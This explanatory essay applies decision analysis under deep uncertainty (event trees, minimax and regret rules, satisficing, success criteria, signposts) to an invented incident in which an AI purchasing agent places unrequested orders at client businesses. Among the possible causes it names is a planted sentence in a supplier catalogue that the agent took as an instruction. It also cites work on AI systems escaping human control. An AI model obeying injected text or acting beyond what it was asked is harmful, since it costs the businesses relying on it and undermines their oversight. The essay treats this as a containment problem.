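# Structured Decision Analysis for AI Incidents Under Deep Uncertainty

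## AI incidents, deep uncertainty and the parts of a decision structure

An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour or use of an AI system causes harm or breaks the limits set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. A responder is anyone with authority to decide or carry out the response, whether in a company, a customer organisation or a government. Responders often have to act before they know why a system misbehaved or how far the problem has spread. Structured decision analysis gives them a decision structure, a written arrangement of questions, criteria and actions that guides the response. Nuclear engineers, oil-well engineers, volcanologists, doctors and fire commanders used such structures long before anyone proposed them for AI.

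### An invented incident

The following incident is invented. A software company sells a purchasing agent, an AI system that reads a business's stock records, writes to suppliers and places orders without a person approving each one. It runs at 400 businesses, including restaurants, builders and 30 medical clinics. The developer hosts 340 of the copies, and the other 60 run on customers' own servers. In a normal ten-hour working day, the agent places about 20,000 orders, or 50 per business, and customers dispute roughly one in 2,000.

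At nine on a Tuesday morning, three customers telephone the developer. Since eight o'clock, their agents have placed 41 orders and messaged suppliers to propose new delivery dates, all without being asked. The cause may be an update that the developer released the previous Friday. It may also be a stolen password, a fault in stock software that all three customers use, or a sentence that someone planted in a supplier's online catalogue and that the agent took for an instruction. Nobody knows whether the other 397 businesses are unaffected or have not looked.

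The responders could watch for a while, leaving the agent running and reading its logs. This disrupts nobody's work and may reveal the cause, but unrequested orders keep going out, and goods that have left a warehouse are expensive to send back.

They could restrict what the agent can do. *SoK* (2026), a review of how AI agents can be attacked, describes pausing the agent's tools, switching it to a dry run in which it only proposes actions, requiring a person's approval, and revoking its short-lived credentials, all while preserving the state of the session for investigators. If approving an order took two minutes, each business would spend 100 minutes a day on checking, and people who approve fifty orders in a row may stop reading them. If only orders were restricted, the messages would still go out.

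Rollback means replacing a deployed AI system with an earlier version. It would help if Friday's update caused the incident, but not if the cause was a stolen password, and it would bring back any faults the update had fixed. Shutdown would stop more, but 400 businesses would then have to order by hand, and a clinic might run short of supplies. The developer could switch off its own 340 copies within minutes, but it would depend on customers to switch off the other 60.

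Finally, responders can warn others. A supplier can hold a doubtful shipment only if someone has warned them about it. But warnings somewhat damage the developer's reputation, and a false alarm may make people more likely to ignore the next warning.

No single responder can take all of these actions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, assigns disabling affected applications and cutting compromised connections to organisations that use an AI system, while the provider can revoke access, restore a version known to be safe or restrict what agents may do. Any of these can serve as containment, which means stopping an incident from spreading, whether or not its cause is known. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) deals with far graver cases, in which an AI system has escaped human control, but its distinction between containing a threat and removing it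 is useful here too. Containment has to end the system's freedom to operate, and removal can come afterwards. The purchasing agent's developer could likewise stop the orders on Tuesday and find the cause on Thursday.

Some organisations restrict AI systems or features after an incident. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) found explicit responses in 6,893 of 9,705 media articles about AI incidents. Of the 23,994 labels assigned to those responses, 9,629 did not fit an earlier classification built from 13 published frameworks. One of the categories added to cover them is corrective and restrictive actions, which includes limits on systems and features. The counts are of reported actions and don't measure whether those actions worked.

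### Deep uncertainty, known odds and ordinary ignorance

At nine o'clock, the responders lack some facts that they can find out by ten past. They can call a fourth business to ask whether someone there approved the odd-looking order in its account, and the developer can look up which copies received Friday's update. This is ordinary ignorance, and it is sensible to remove it if the check takes less time than the harm takes to grow.

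Other unknowns have known odds. The developer cannot tell which of tomorrow's orders customers will dispute, but it expects about ten, based on its records. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved the word "risk" for cases like this, in which calculation or past statistics show how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances. Knight used "uncertainty" for the rest, which usually arises because the situation is so nearly unique that nobody can form such a group. The responders' most pressing question, whether the trouble will stay at three businesses, is uncertain in this sense. They cannot estimate the odds because they have no collection of similar past incidents.

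The modern term for their position comes from long-range planning. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, spoke of deep uncertainty where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the model that relates the main forces at work, the probability distributions for its key variables, and the value to set on different outcomes. They had decades in mind, but they presented long-term policy as one example of a wider class of problems, and nothing in the definition depends on the length of time. For an incident the first two parts matter most. Deep uncertainty is then a situation in which those deciding do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the outcomes are. (Disputes over value happen as well: the clinics fear a shutdown more than the suppliers do.)

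A responder can always name a probability. Knight granted that a person facing a single case turns an opinion into odds and acts the same way whether or not those odds are measurable. But an incident rarely has just one person deciding. Suppose the developer's engineer puts the chance of wider spread at one in ten and a clinic manager puts it at one in two. If the engineer would keep the agent running at those odds and the manager would not, they need a way to settle the difference, and no record exists that could settle it. Lempert and colleagues' definition covers this case with the words "cannot agree".

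### Why AI incidents often qualify

Thousands of news articles report AI incidents, but comparable cases are much rarer. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found that incident records often show that something happened but not which tools or capabilities the AI system used. It is also hard to separate the system's part in the harm from that of the people around it, and estimates of damage vary widely between sources. A responder who searches the databases for earlier purchasing-agent failures may find several but be unable to tell whether any had the same cause.

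AI systems also change quickly. The agent that went wrong on Tuesday differs slightly from the one that ran without complaint in the spring. Failures can also be hard to see. Jackson and colleagues point out that language models can fail in ways that mask the error in their output, and that the logic behind their decisions is opaque. An unrequested order from the purchasing agent looks like all the others because it has a real supplier, a plausible quantity and the right price.

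Much of the harm happens where the developer cannot see it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers often assess models early, while many harms appear only after other firms have built the models into their products. Researchers must often use surveys and voluntary reports to reconstruct where and how models run. Customers see the harm but lack the developer's evidence about the model. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) work through a fictional robotics company's decision about using an AI coding agent. Such a customer would benefit from a safety case for the model, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe, but developers of the most advanced AI do not currently make safety cases available. The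 study concerns decisions to deploy, which leave more time for questions than an incident does.

Many AI incidents involve no deep uncertainty. If a shop's chatbot quotes last year's prices because nobody replaced a file, someone will find the outdated file within a few hours.

### Which estimates are missing

Quantitative models of AI risk do exist. Jackson and colleagues describe a method, published by Murray and others in 2025, that divides a scenario into the frequency of the event that starts it, the chance that the following steps succeed, and the size of the harm. In its simplest form the expected damage per year is

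F × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × H

where F is the number of starting events per year, each p is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have happened, and H is the harm at the end. Experts estimate the quantities, partly from scores on capability tests. A computer then draws values at random from the range of their estimates, many times over, and so produces a range for the result. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have applied the approach in nine models of cyberattack risk.

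For the purchasing agent, the starting event has already happened, so the responders no longer need F. They need the later terms separately for each action, which means estimating the probability that bad orders continue after a restriction, after a rollback and after a shutdown. These are the least reliable estimates in the field. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many controls on advanced AI systems have no sustained record of use to judge their effectiveness by.

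The steps also depend on one another. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. Most current models assume that the parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Suppose that a restriction and a shutdown each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. But if the only cause of either failure is an intruder with an administrator's password that defeats both, they fail together one time in ten. Nobody knows on Tuesday morning which figure applies.

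Checking the models is harder still. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred, and Jackson and colleagues add that near misses, which might have served as substitutes, are poorly documented. As AI becomes part of ordinary operations, researchers also find it harder to measure the baseline of what attackers achieve without it. Where data are sparse, a small change in assumptions can reverse a model's conclusion. The paper by Jackson and colleagues concerns catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control, so some of these problems may apply less to a purchasing agent. A developer could not collect useful statistics on unwanted orders by ten o'clock, but such orders are common enough that it could do so eventually.

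A number based on little evidence can do harm. Risk standards allow qualitative as well as quantitative measures, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Jackson and colleagues argue that building a risk model is useful even before anyone has put numbers into it, because the work reveals hidden assumptions, gaps in the evidence and the steps on which everything else depends. A response team can therefore benefit from building a model without assigning probabilities.

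### The parts of a decision structure

An event tree is a diagram that starts from one event and branches at each later question until it reaches the possible outcomes. *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2013), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), uses a parachute jump as its example. If the main parachute works, the jumper floats to the ground. If it fails, the next question is whether the reserve works, so two questions lead to three outcomes. Engineers normally attach a probability to each branch, but the diagram is complete without them.

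A tree for the purchasing agent can have the same shape. The responders first restrict the agent so that a person must approve every order and message, then check whether anything still reaches a supplier without approval. If nothing does, they have contained the incident, though they may not yet know its cause. If something does, they shut the agent down and check whether every running copy has stopped. If every copy has, the incident is contained, with 400 businesses ordering by hand. Otherwise, the incident continues.

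The initiating event is the first event in an event tree. For a nuclear plant, the NRC's *Event tree* entry describes it as a challenge to plant operation. Here it could be the developer's confirmation that agents at two or more businesses have sent orders nobody requested. Defining it this way lets the response begin while the cause is still in dispute.

A branch question is a question at which the tree divides, such as whether every running copy has stopped. The nearest nuclear term is "top event", because engineers write these items across the top of the diagram. The NRC's *Top event* entry explains that they represent the systems needed to keep the plant safe. An end state is the outcome of one path through the tree, such as "Contained, with all ordering by hand". A team that has written down that end state in advance may remember to ask the clinics how long their supplies will last.

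A success criterion is the observable condition that must hold before a step counts as having worked. For a restriction, a good criterion is that for sixty minutes no supplier receives an order or message from any of the 400 businesses unless a named person has approved it. "The restriction is on" is inadequate because it describes an action but not its effect. Responders should check the suppliers' records, because the agent's own log may be part of the failure.

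A decision point is a time or condition, set in advance, at which responders must choose whether to continue, change or reverse the response. The end of those sixty minutes is a decision point. A trigger is an observation that activates a decision point or an action. For example, a single unapproved order after ten minutes could require responders to make that choice early.

None of this protects responders against a possibility that nobody thought of. Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can name how a system may fail, and Jackson and colleagues judge this a poor fit for AI systems that work in open-ended settings. Removing the probabilities from a tree does not solve this problem. For instance, if the agent has begun to open new supplier accounts, the two questions above will not reveal it, and responders will have to notice it themselves when they stop at a decision point and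 look again.

A decision structure can use many numbers without using probabilities. Customers normally dispute about one order an hour across all 400 businesses, so the developer might switch every agent to human approval once there are ten disputes in an hour. Both figures are counts and don't express the chance that the incident will spread, so the engineer and the clinic manager can agree that the tenth dispute has arrived while disagreeing completely about what will follow. Choosing the threshold still requires a judgement about trade-offs. At five an hour, staff would spend more mornings checking harmless orders, and at twenty, more unwanted goods would leave the warehouse before anyone stepped in.

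## Choosing a response without probabilities

A threshold such as ten disputes an hour determines when responders must act, but not which action they should take. At nine on Tuesday morning, the purchasing agent's developer can watch the agent, restrict it or shut it down, but nobody can state the probabilities that would normally decide the choice. Statisticians and economists proposed several rules for such choices in the 1950s, and policy analysts later developed methods for larger problems. Instead of probabilities, the rules require a list of the circumstances that might hold and an estimate of how bad the outcome of each action would be in each of them.

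### A table of losses

Suppose the responders narrow the possibilities to three. An isolated fault affects only the three businesses that called. A slow systemic fault is present in all 400 agents, but the bad orders build up over several days. A fast systemic fault is also present in all 400, and hundreds of suppliers will have bad orders by the afternoon. The figures below are invented. They count losses from nine o'clock onwards and measure disputed goods, staff time and missed sales in one unit, which might be a thousand dollars.

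| Action | Isolated fault | Slow systemic fault | Fast systemic fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Restrict | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Watch | 0 | 60 | 100 |

Shutdown costs the same in every column because 400 businesses have to order by hand whatever the cause. This assumes that every copy stops. If some of the 60 copies on customers' own servers kept running during a fast fault, shutdown would cost more in the last column. Restriction costs little if the fault is isolated, but more in a fast fault because tired staff approve some of the bad orders.

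Measuring every loss in a single unit obscures a difference that matters to the clinics, because running out of dressings is a different kind of loss from paying for unwanted flour. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950), which founded the general theory of such choices, allows for this difference. When some errors cause deaths and others only cost money, the person deciding can first limit the graver errors and then compare the remaining options. Before consulting the table, the responders could likewise reject any action that leaves a clinic without supplies.

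### Dominance and the worst loss

One action dominates another if it costs no more in any circumstance and less in at least one. Restriction would dominate a rollback that cost 20, 45 and 80, so the responders could discard the rollback. Savage (1972) noted in *The Foundations of Statistics* that people with different opinions about the odds will still agree on which actions dominate which, provided they agree on what is impossible. The engineer and the clinic manager could therefore agree to rule out the rollback. But dominance eliminates none of the three remaining actions, because each costs the least in one column.

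Under the minimax loss rule, the responders find the worst loss in each row and choose the action whose worst loss is smallest. The worst losses are 40 for shutdown, 70 for restriction and 100 for watching, so the responders choose shutdown. Wald thought the rule was generally reasonable when the circumstances have no probabilities or the person deciding does not know them. If the figures are right, choosing shutdown guarantees that the developer will not lose more than 40.

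The guarantee has a drawback, which Savage illustrated with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs one unit. Using it brings a benefit of one unit if it is sound and an injury equivalent to losing ten if it isn't. An owner who follows minimax loss throws the ladder away no matter how many tests suggest that it is sound, because no other choice guarantees a loss of one unit or less.

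The developer would likewise have no reason to telephone a fourth business before switching off all the others. A fast fault causes a loss of at least 40 whatever the response, and shutdown already limits the worst loss to 40, so even a free and perfect test could not lower it. Using a test that could miss a fast fault would raise the worst loss.

### Regret

Regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best action would have been in the same circumstances. The best actions in the three columns cost 0, 30 and 40. Subtracting these from the losses gives the regrets:

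| Action | Isolated fault | Slow systemic fault | Fast systemic fault | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 40 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Restrict | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Watch | 0 | 30 | 60 | 60 |

Under minimax regret, responders choose the action whose greatest regret is smallest, which here is restriction. This rule no longer counts the loss that a fast fault causes whatever responders do, so evidence becomes valuable again. A free and perfect test would reduce the greatest regret to zero.

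Savage called this quantity "loss" because "regret" might suggest that people always find out what they missed, and often they don't. For example, if the developer shuts down at nine, nobody may ever learn whether the fault would have spread.

Savage did not think the rule should be followed in every case, either. *The Foundations of Statistics* defends it by imagining an argument with someone who has a tip that another action is better. The person following the rule can answer that their own greatest regret is small, and ask whether the challenger can say the same. This is persuasive if that regret is small compared with what the alternatives put at risk. Here the greatest regret is 30 for restriction and 40 for shutdown, so the case for restriction is weak, and modest changes to the estimates would reverse the choice. If shutdown cost 34 instead of 40, its greatest regret would be 34 and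 restriction's would be 36, so the responders would shut down.

### An option that nobody chooses

Now suppose a contractor offers to do the ordering for all 400 businesses by hand for a fee of 90. The developer's insurer would repay 70 of this if the fault proved systemic and fast, so the new option costs 90, 90 and 20.

The offer lowers the best possible result in a fast fault from 40 to 20, which adds 20 to the regret of every other action in that column. The greatest regret is now 40 for shutdown, 50 for restriction, 80 for watching and 90 for the contractor. Responders who follow minimax regret turn the contractor down but switch from restriction to shutdown, even though the offer doesn't change the results of either action.

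Savage attributed this objection to the statistician Chernoff and compared the behaviour to that of a customer who, on hearing that the butcher has geese, asks for a duck instead of a chicken. The objection matters to an incident team because it draws up its list of actions in a hurry. Someone who favoured shutdown could get it chosen by adding an extravagant option that nobody would accept.

Leaving the choice partly to chance does not help. Wald and Savage both allowed people to choose by a random draw, such as rolling a die, and to judge the draw by its average result in each circumstance. With the original three actions, the best draw gives shutdown a one-in-three chance and restriction the rest, which brings the greatest average regret down to 20. Once the contractor has made the offer, the best draw gives shutdown two chances in three. It never selects the contractor. (Responders who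 had to explain themselves to a clinic might in any case prefer not to mention a die.)

Savage replied that nobody had claimed minimax regret finds the best action. It is a rule of thumb for people who cannot say what "best" means, either because they reject probabilities for single events or because their own are too vague to use. That is a fair reason to use the rule to narrow a discussion, but a poor one for letting it decide a close case. Fixing the list of actions before an incident would stop anyone from changing the result by adding actions during it, though the original list might still be bad.

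### Good enough in every circumstance

Another approach, which economists call satisficing, is to compare each action with a fixed standard instead of with the other actions. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon doubted that people facing complex choices ever perform the calculations that classical theory requires. Someone selling a house may decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer of at least that much. When the outcome is uncertain, the person looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

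If the developer can bear a loss of up to 50, shutdown is the only one of the three original actions that is satisfactory in every column. At a limit of 70, restriction also qualifies, and the responders can take whichever they can carry out sooner. At a limit of 30, none of the three qualifies. Simon acknowledged that the procedure may produce no answer or several. Adding the contractor's offer cannot disqualify an action that was already good enough, so satisficing avoids the reversal that affects minimax regret. The hard part is setting the limit, which the developer and its customers should do before they know which actions would meet it.

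Satisficing also reduces the work. Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions, looking for moves that led to clearly won games. Eight moves by each player allow roughly 10²⁴ variations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100. Responders save less effort, but once they know that watching could lead to a loss above the limit, they don't need to argue about whether the true figure is 100 or 300.

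Robust decision making applies a related idea to thousands of possible futures instead of three columns. Lempert and colleagues designed it for long-term policy, where analysts look for near-term actions, often adaptable ones, that do acceptably across a wide range of plausible futures. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* describes a cycle in which analysts propose a strategy, identify the clusters of futures in which it does badly, and weigh what they would give up by hedging against them.

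For the purchasing agent, analysts might begin by evaluating restriction. They would vary the number of faulty copies, the rate of bad orders and the share of those orders that human approvers catch, and calculate the loss for each combination. They might find that restriction does badly only where bad orders come quickly and the approvers miss many of them. They could then hedge by testing the approvers with a few fake orders in the first hour. If restriction fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, that doesn't make the probability of failure one in five, because the analysts chose which combinations to run.

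The method suits people who cannot agree on the odds. Lempert and Schlesinger (2001), in *Climate-change Strategy Needs to Be Robust*, recommended robust strategies because a climate policy has to be acceptable to groups with very different estimates of how likely each future is. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, makes a similar case for the most advanced AI systems. When a plan depends on a forecast, people either deadlock over the forecast's assumptions or trust it too much. But they can still tell one another what they would do if a given event occurred, and Mengesha proposes that AI developers, cloud providers and governments file such plans with a public authority in advance. Mengesha reports no trial of this proposal. The method's modelling would take far longer than an hour, so a developer would have to do it before an incident began.

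### Keeping options open

The three actions in the table are commitments for the whole incident, but responders can begin with one and change to another. Suppose they restrict the agent at nine, check at ten whether any unapproved order has reached a supplier, and shut down if one has. This staged plan costs 10 if the fault is isolated and 30 if it is slow, the same as restriction throughout. If the fault is fast, it costs 50, with 10 for the first hour and 40 for the shutdown.

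With the staged plan in place of the contractor's offer, the best results in the three columns are again 0, 30 and 40. The staged plan's regrets are 10, 0 and 10, so its greatest regret is 10, against 30 for restriction alone. It also dominates restriction, so it is the better of the two even without considering regret. Minimax loss still favors immediate shutdown, whose greatest loss is 40, against 50 for the staged plan. A developer that could not survive a loss of 50 would be right to take the minimax result seriously.

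Savage expected minimax regret to be most convincing in cases like this. The greatest regret tends to be small when people can make an easy observation before committing themselves, because the effort of observing does not grow with the stakes. Wald's related reason for working in stages was that the results so far can guide what to observe next. But he also warned that in agricultural trials, making one observation at a time could take so long that the answer would be almost worthless. The developer should therefore telephone twenty businesses at the same time on Tuesday morning.

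Option value is the benefit of being able to change course after learning more. In Savage's example, a shopper can buy up to three pounds of grapes without knowing how good they are. The best purchase without tasting is one pound, worth one unit of satisfaction. Tasting a few grapes first lets the shopper buy more or less, which raises average satisfaction to about 1.26, so the taste is worth up to about 0.26. It has this value only because some results would change the purchase. If the developer would keep the restriction in place whatever the ten o'clock check showed, the check would have no value for this decision.

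An action can also preserve or destroy later options. Responders who only watch can still shut the system down later, but they lose the chance to stop goods that leave the warehouse in the meantime. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) favoured policies with built-in ways to adapt as circumstances change. Its example is a safety valve in climate policy that secures emissions cuts but keeps them from becoming too expensive. A restriction could similarly let a clinic's routine orders through if its stocks fell below three days' supply.

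Strategies for handling uncertainty without precise forecasts are common. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023) collects more than 110 that people use in at least two different fields, including contingency plans, automatic containment and early investments that make better choices available later. The collection is evidence that practitioners in unrelated fields use the same strategies, but Gutfraind did not measure how much the strategies improve their results.

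The staged plan depends on an accurate check. If the check misses a fast fault, the restriction stays in place, the loss is 70 and the regret rises to 30, the same as without a second stage. If the fault is isolated but the check wrongly leads to a shutdown, the loss is 10 from the restriction plus 40 from the shutdown. Watching would have caused no loss, so the regret is 50, which is higher than for a missed fault or for shutting down at nine.

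### The Bayesian objection

Many statisticians would say that the responders always had probabilities. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can always have. The right action is then the one with the lowest expected loss, which is the average of its possible losses weighted by their probabilities.

Savage derived this view from the way people rank actions. Suppose a responder can put all possible actions in a consistent order of preference, and that this order obeys the sure-thing principle: someone who would prefer restriction to shutdown on learning that Friday's update was to blame, and also on learning that it was not, should prefer restriction before finding out. Given a few further assumptions, the responder chooses as if by definite probabilities, even without stating them. Wald's own mathematics has a similar implication, since under general conditions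 a minimax choice is also the best choice for someone with a particular, very pessimistic set of probabilities.

The contractor's offer leads to the same conclusion. Chernoff observed that a method free of such reversals must rank all actions in a single order, and Savage added that if this order also obeys the sure-thing principle, it practically amounts to having probabilities. Minimax loss produces a single order but breaks the principle, because when all actions have the same worst loss in one column, it ignores every difference between them in the others.

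Rules without probabilities also ignore useful knowledge. Savage imagined an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Someone following minimax regret would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, although almost anyone could see that the engines would probably last. The same problem arises in the loss table if somebody adds a column in which the agent empties every customer's bank account, with a loss of 40 under shutdown and 5,000 under restriction or watching. Both minimax rules then lead to shutdown, however far-fetched the column is. The responders can leave it out only by judging it too unlikely to list, which is itself a judgement about probability.

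By 1972, Savage had lost faith in the minimax rules, which he considered ill-founded devices of rival schools of statistics. His objection is strong enough to refute any claim that these rules are the only rational response to deep uncertainty, but it does not give the engineer and the clinic manager a probability they can both accept.

### Ranges and break-even points

One reply is that beliefs are often too vague for a single number. Savage admitted this. In theory, a person can determine the probability that the next president will be a Democrat to any number of decimal places, but in practice nobody can. Attaching probabilities to the possible probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because averaging them produces a single number again. In a footnote added to the later edition, Savage mentions a more promising idea, now known as imprecise probability, which represents a person's belief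 by a set of probabilities. A responder might say that the chance of a fast fault is between 30% and 45% and decline to be more exact.

Whether such a range is narrow enough depends on where the choice changes. Break-even analysis finds that point by working backwards from the losses. Suppose Monday's orders were normal at all 400 businesses, and the responders take this to rule out a slow fault. If *p* is the probability of a fast fault, the expected losses are:

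- Watch: 100*p*
- Restrict: 10(1 − *p*) + 70*p* = 10 + 60*p*
- Shut down: 40

Watching has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below one quarter, restriction when *p* is between one quarter and one half, and shutdown when *p* is above one half. The responder whose range runs from 30% to 45% should therefore restrict, and does not need to narrow the range.

Savage used a bound in this way to choose between two methods of estimating an unknown proportion from a very large sample. The minimax method beats the ordinary one only if the true proportion is close to one half, and then by very little. Someone who thinks there is less than an 84% chance that the proportion lies between 0.4 and 0.6 should prefer the ordinary method, and most people could tell whether their probability is below 84% without working out their beliefs in detail.

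The engineer put the chance of wider spread at one in ten, and the clinic manager put it at one in two. With a slow fault ruled out, wider spread can only mean a fast fault. The engineer then has no reason to want a shutdown, and the manager finds restriction and shutdown equally good, so they can agree not to shut down yet. They still disagree about watching, but to settle that they only need to find out whether the chance is above or below one in four, and calling a few more businesses might be enough.

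If it doesn't, Savage suggested that a group compromise by choosing the action whose largest objection from any member is smallest. By the engineer's odds, the expected loss from restriction is 6 higher than from the best action, and the expected loss from shutdown is 30 higher. By the manager's odds, the expected loss from watching is 10 higher than from the best action. The largest objection is 6 for restriction, 10 for watching and 30 for shutdown, so they restrict. Savage pointed out two defects in the rule. The choice doesn't depend on how many people hold each opinion, and members can gain by lying. By claiming to be certain of a fast fault, the manager could raise the largest objection to restriction to 30, the same as for shutdown.

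Regret can also be used to evaluate decisions based on estimated probabilities. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (Manski, 2021) examines doctors' choice between keeping a patient under surveillance and treating aggressively, which resembles the choice between watching an AI system and shutting it down. The doctor acts as if an estimated probability of illness were exact, and Manski judges that practice by the greatest regret it could lead to.

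The break-even points depend on the losses and on whether a slow fault is possible. If the loss from restriction in a fast fault were 100 instead of 70, restriction would beat shutdown only when *p* was below one third. If there is a 30% chance of a slow fault, restriction beats shutdown only when the chance of a fast one is below 40%. Watching can't beat restriction in that case, because it does so only when the two chances total less than 25%.

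The staged plan can instead raise the value of *p* at which immediate shutdown becomes the better choice. If the ten o'clock check always catches a fast fault and never raises a false alarm, the staged plan has a lower expected loss than immediate shutdown until *p* reaches 75%. That limit drops to 60% if the check catches half of all fast faults, and to 50% if it catches none. An engineer and a manager who both put *p* at around 65% might do better to find out how reliable the check is than to keep refining their estimate of *p*.

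## How to build an event tree with success criteria and decision points

The staged plan for the purchasing agent depends on a check at ten o'clock. If an unapproved order has reached a supplier since the restriction began, the responders shut the agent down. They then have to find out whether the order was in fact unapproved, whether all 400 copies have stopped, and when they can safely switch the agent on again. An event tree puts these questions in order, and success criteria define in advance what counts as an answer to each. Nuclear engineers used both to calculate probabilities, but much of the method works without probabilities.

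### Event trees in reactor studies

In the 1970s, nuclear plants had not been running long enough for anyone to estimate the risk of rare accidents from records alone. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the reactor safety study WASH-1400, describes how the study's analysts addressed this problem by adapting the decision trees that businesses used for choices with uncertain results. The analysts called their diagrams event trees because a reactor's safety systems are largely automatic, so an accident involves few decisions.

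Their main example starts with a broken pipe in a reactor's cooling system. Five functions then matter: stopping the nuclear reaction, cooling the core, removing radioactivity from the air inside the containment building, removing heat from the building, and keeping the building intact. Each function works or fails, so the full tree has 2⁵ = 32 paths. To simplify the example, the analysts dropped the question about stopping the reaction. They also split core cooling into two phases, early water injection and later recirculation, which brought the tree back to five questions and 32 paths.

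Many of those paths made no physical sense. If the injection fails, the core melts whether or not the recirculation pumps work, so the analysts deleted the question about the pumps from those paths. A molten core also breaches the building, so they deleted the question about the building too. If heat removal fails, the pumps and the building eventually fail as well. These deletions left twelve paths. The analysts kept the question about heat removal even on paths where the core had melted, because the answer affects how and when the building fails.

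They arranged the questions roughly in chronological order, and put a function early if its failure would make others fail. For a large pipe break in one type of reactor, the finished trees had about 150 paths, compared with about 4,000 if every combination had been included.

### Event trees without probabilities

A response team can cut paths from its event tree by working out which failures cause or cancel others, without estimating how likely any of them is. The analysts cut the 32 paths to 12 this way.

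Without reliable probabilities, the team can't rank the paths by likelihood. The WASH-1400 analysts could ignore a path if others with the same consequences were much more likely. They also left out some events they considered too improbable, such as a steam explosion inside the containment building of one reactor type. The team responding to the purchasing agent can safely delete only impossible paths. They have to divide their attention among the rest by other criteria, such as how quickly the harm grows and whether anyone can undo it.

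An event tree for an AI incident has to include more decisions than one for a reactor, so it needs decision points as well as branch questions. A reactor's emergency pump starts automatically when the pressure falls, but a person has to decide whether to shut down an AI system that 30 clinics rely on.

### How much counts as success

The ESBWR, a reactor design, has six heat exchangers for cooling its containment building. *Accident Sequence Analysis*, part of the design's risk assessment, counts containment cooling as successful if at least four work, because heat and flow calculations showed that four were enough in every accident considered. If only three work, it treats the function as lost. WASH-1400 took the same approach to a spray system with four sets of equipment, requiring two to work even though one alone would have removed a significant amount of heat.

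By this standard, a shutdown that stops 397 of 400 copies has failed, because the remaining three can keep ordering. A team that accepts 397 on a busy morning may also find it easy to accept 380. If the team would accept a partial shutdown, it should write down beforehand the minimum number of copies that must be stopped and the reason for it.

The reasons for a success criterion matter because equally competent engineers can choose different numbers. Dennis, Campbell and Helton (2018) report in *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC's PRA Models* that reactors which should behave alike in an accident sometimes have different success criteria. Some analysts used cautious design calculations and others used more realistic ones, with different assumptions. If analysts can differ this much about physics, two AI developers will probably disagree about how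 many minutes of inactivity prove that an agent has stopped.

A success criterion also needs a duration. The ESBWR analysts distinguish safe conditions, which meet the requirements now, from stable ones, which the plant can maintain. If the core is cool for the first 24 hours but the plant has no effective way to keep it stable until hour 72, they record the path as core damage. The purchasing agent could be safe at 11 a.m., with every copy stopped, but not stable, because a scheduled job will restart one of them at 2 a.m. the next day. Watching for thirty minutes would not reveal that job, so the responders have to inspect the schedules.

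### Signposts and triggers

Deciding in advance which observation will change a plan owes much to military planning. After the Cold War, the US Army could no longer plan for one likely future. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposed that planners list the assumptions a plan depends on, work out how each could fail, and choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable. Planners can then take shaping actions, which influence whether the assumption fails, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Dewar's later book with the same main title adds that the likelihood of a plan's success does not drive the method.

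The restriction on the purchasing agent rests on the assumption that nothing reaches a supplier without a person's approval. An unapproved order in a supplier's inbox is a signpost that this assumption has failed. Testing the approvers with fake orders is a shaping action, because it may keep them alert. Preparing paper order forms for the clinics is a hedging action.

Good signposts are hard to find. Dewar and colleagues describe a workshop on a future in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's peacekeeper. Despite considerable effort, the participants found no single event that would show this was happening. Even UN interventions in three of the next four conflicts would not have been enough. A signpost should also be difficult to fake. An intruder with the developer's password could alter the agent's log, but would find it much harder to alter the inboxes of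 hundreds of suppliers.

Later work on adaptive policy distinguishes the signpost, which people monitor, from the trigger, which is the value at which they act. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2019) judges a signpost by its relevance, meaning how closely it follows what matters, and its observability, meaning how accurately and precisely people can measure it. These often conflict. A flood planner may care most about the flood expected once in a hundred years, but it is so rare that tracking it is nearly impossible. The flood expected once in ten years is less relevant but easier to estimate. For the purchasing agent, the final cost of the bad orders is highly relevant, but nobody will know it for weeks. A reasonable substitute is the number of unapproved orders in suppliers' inboxes, which responders can get within minutes.

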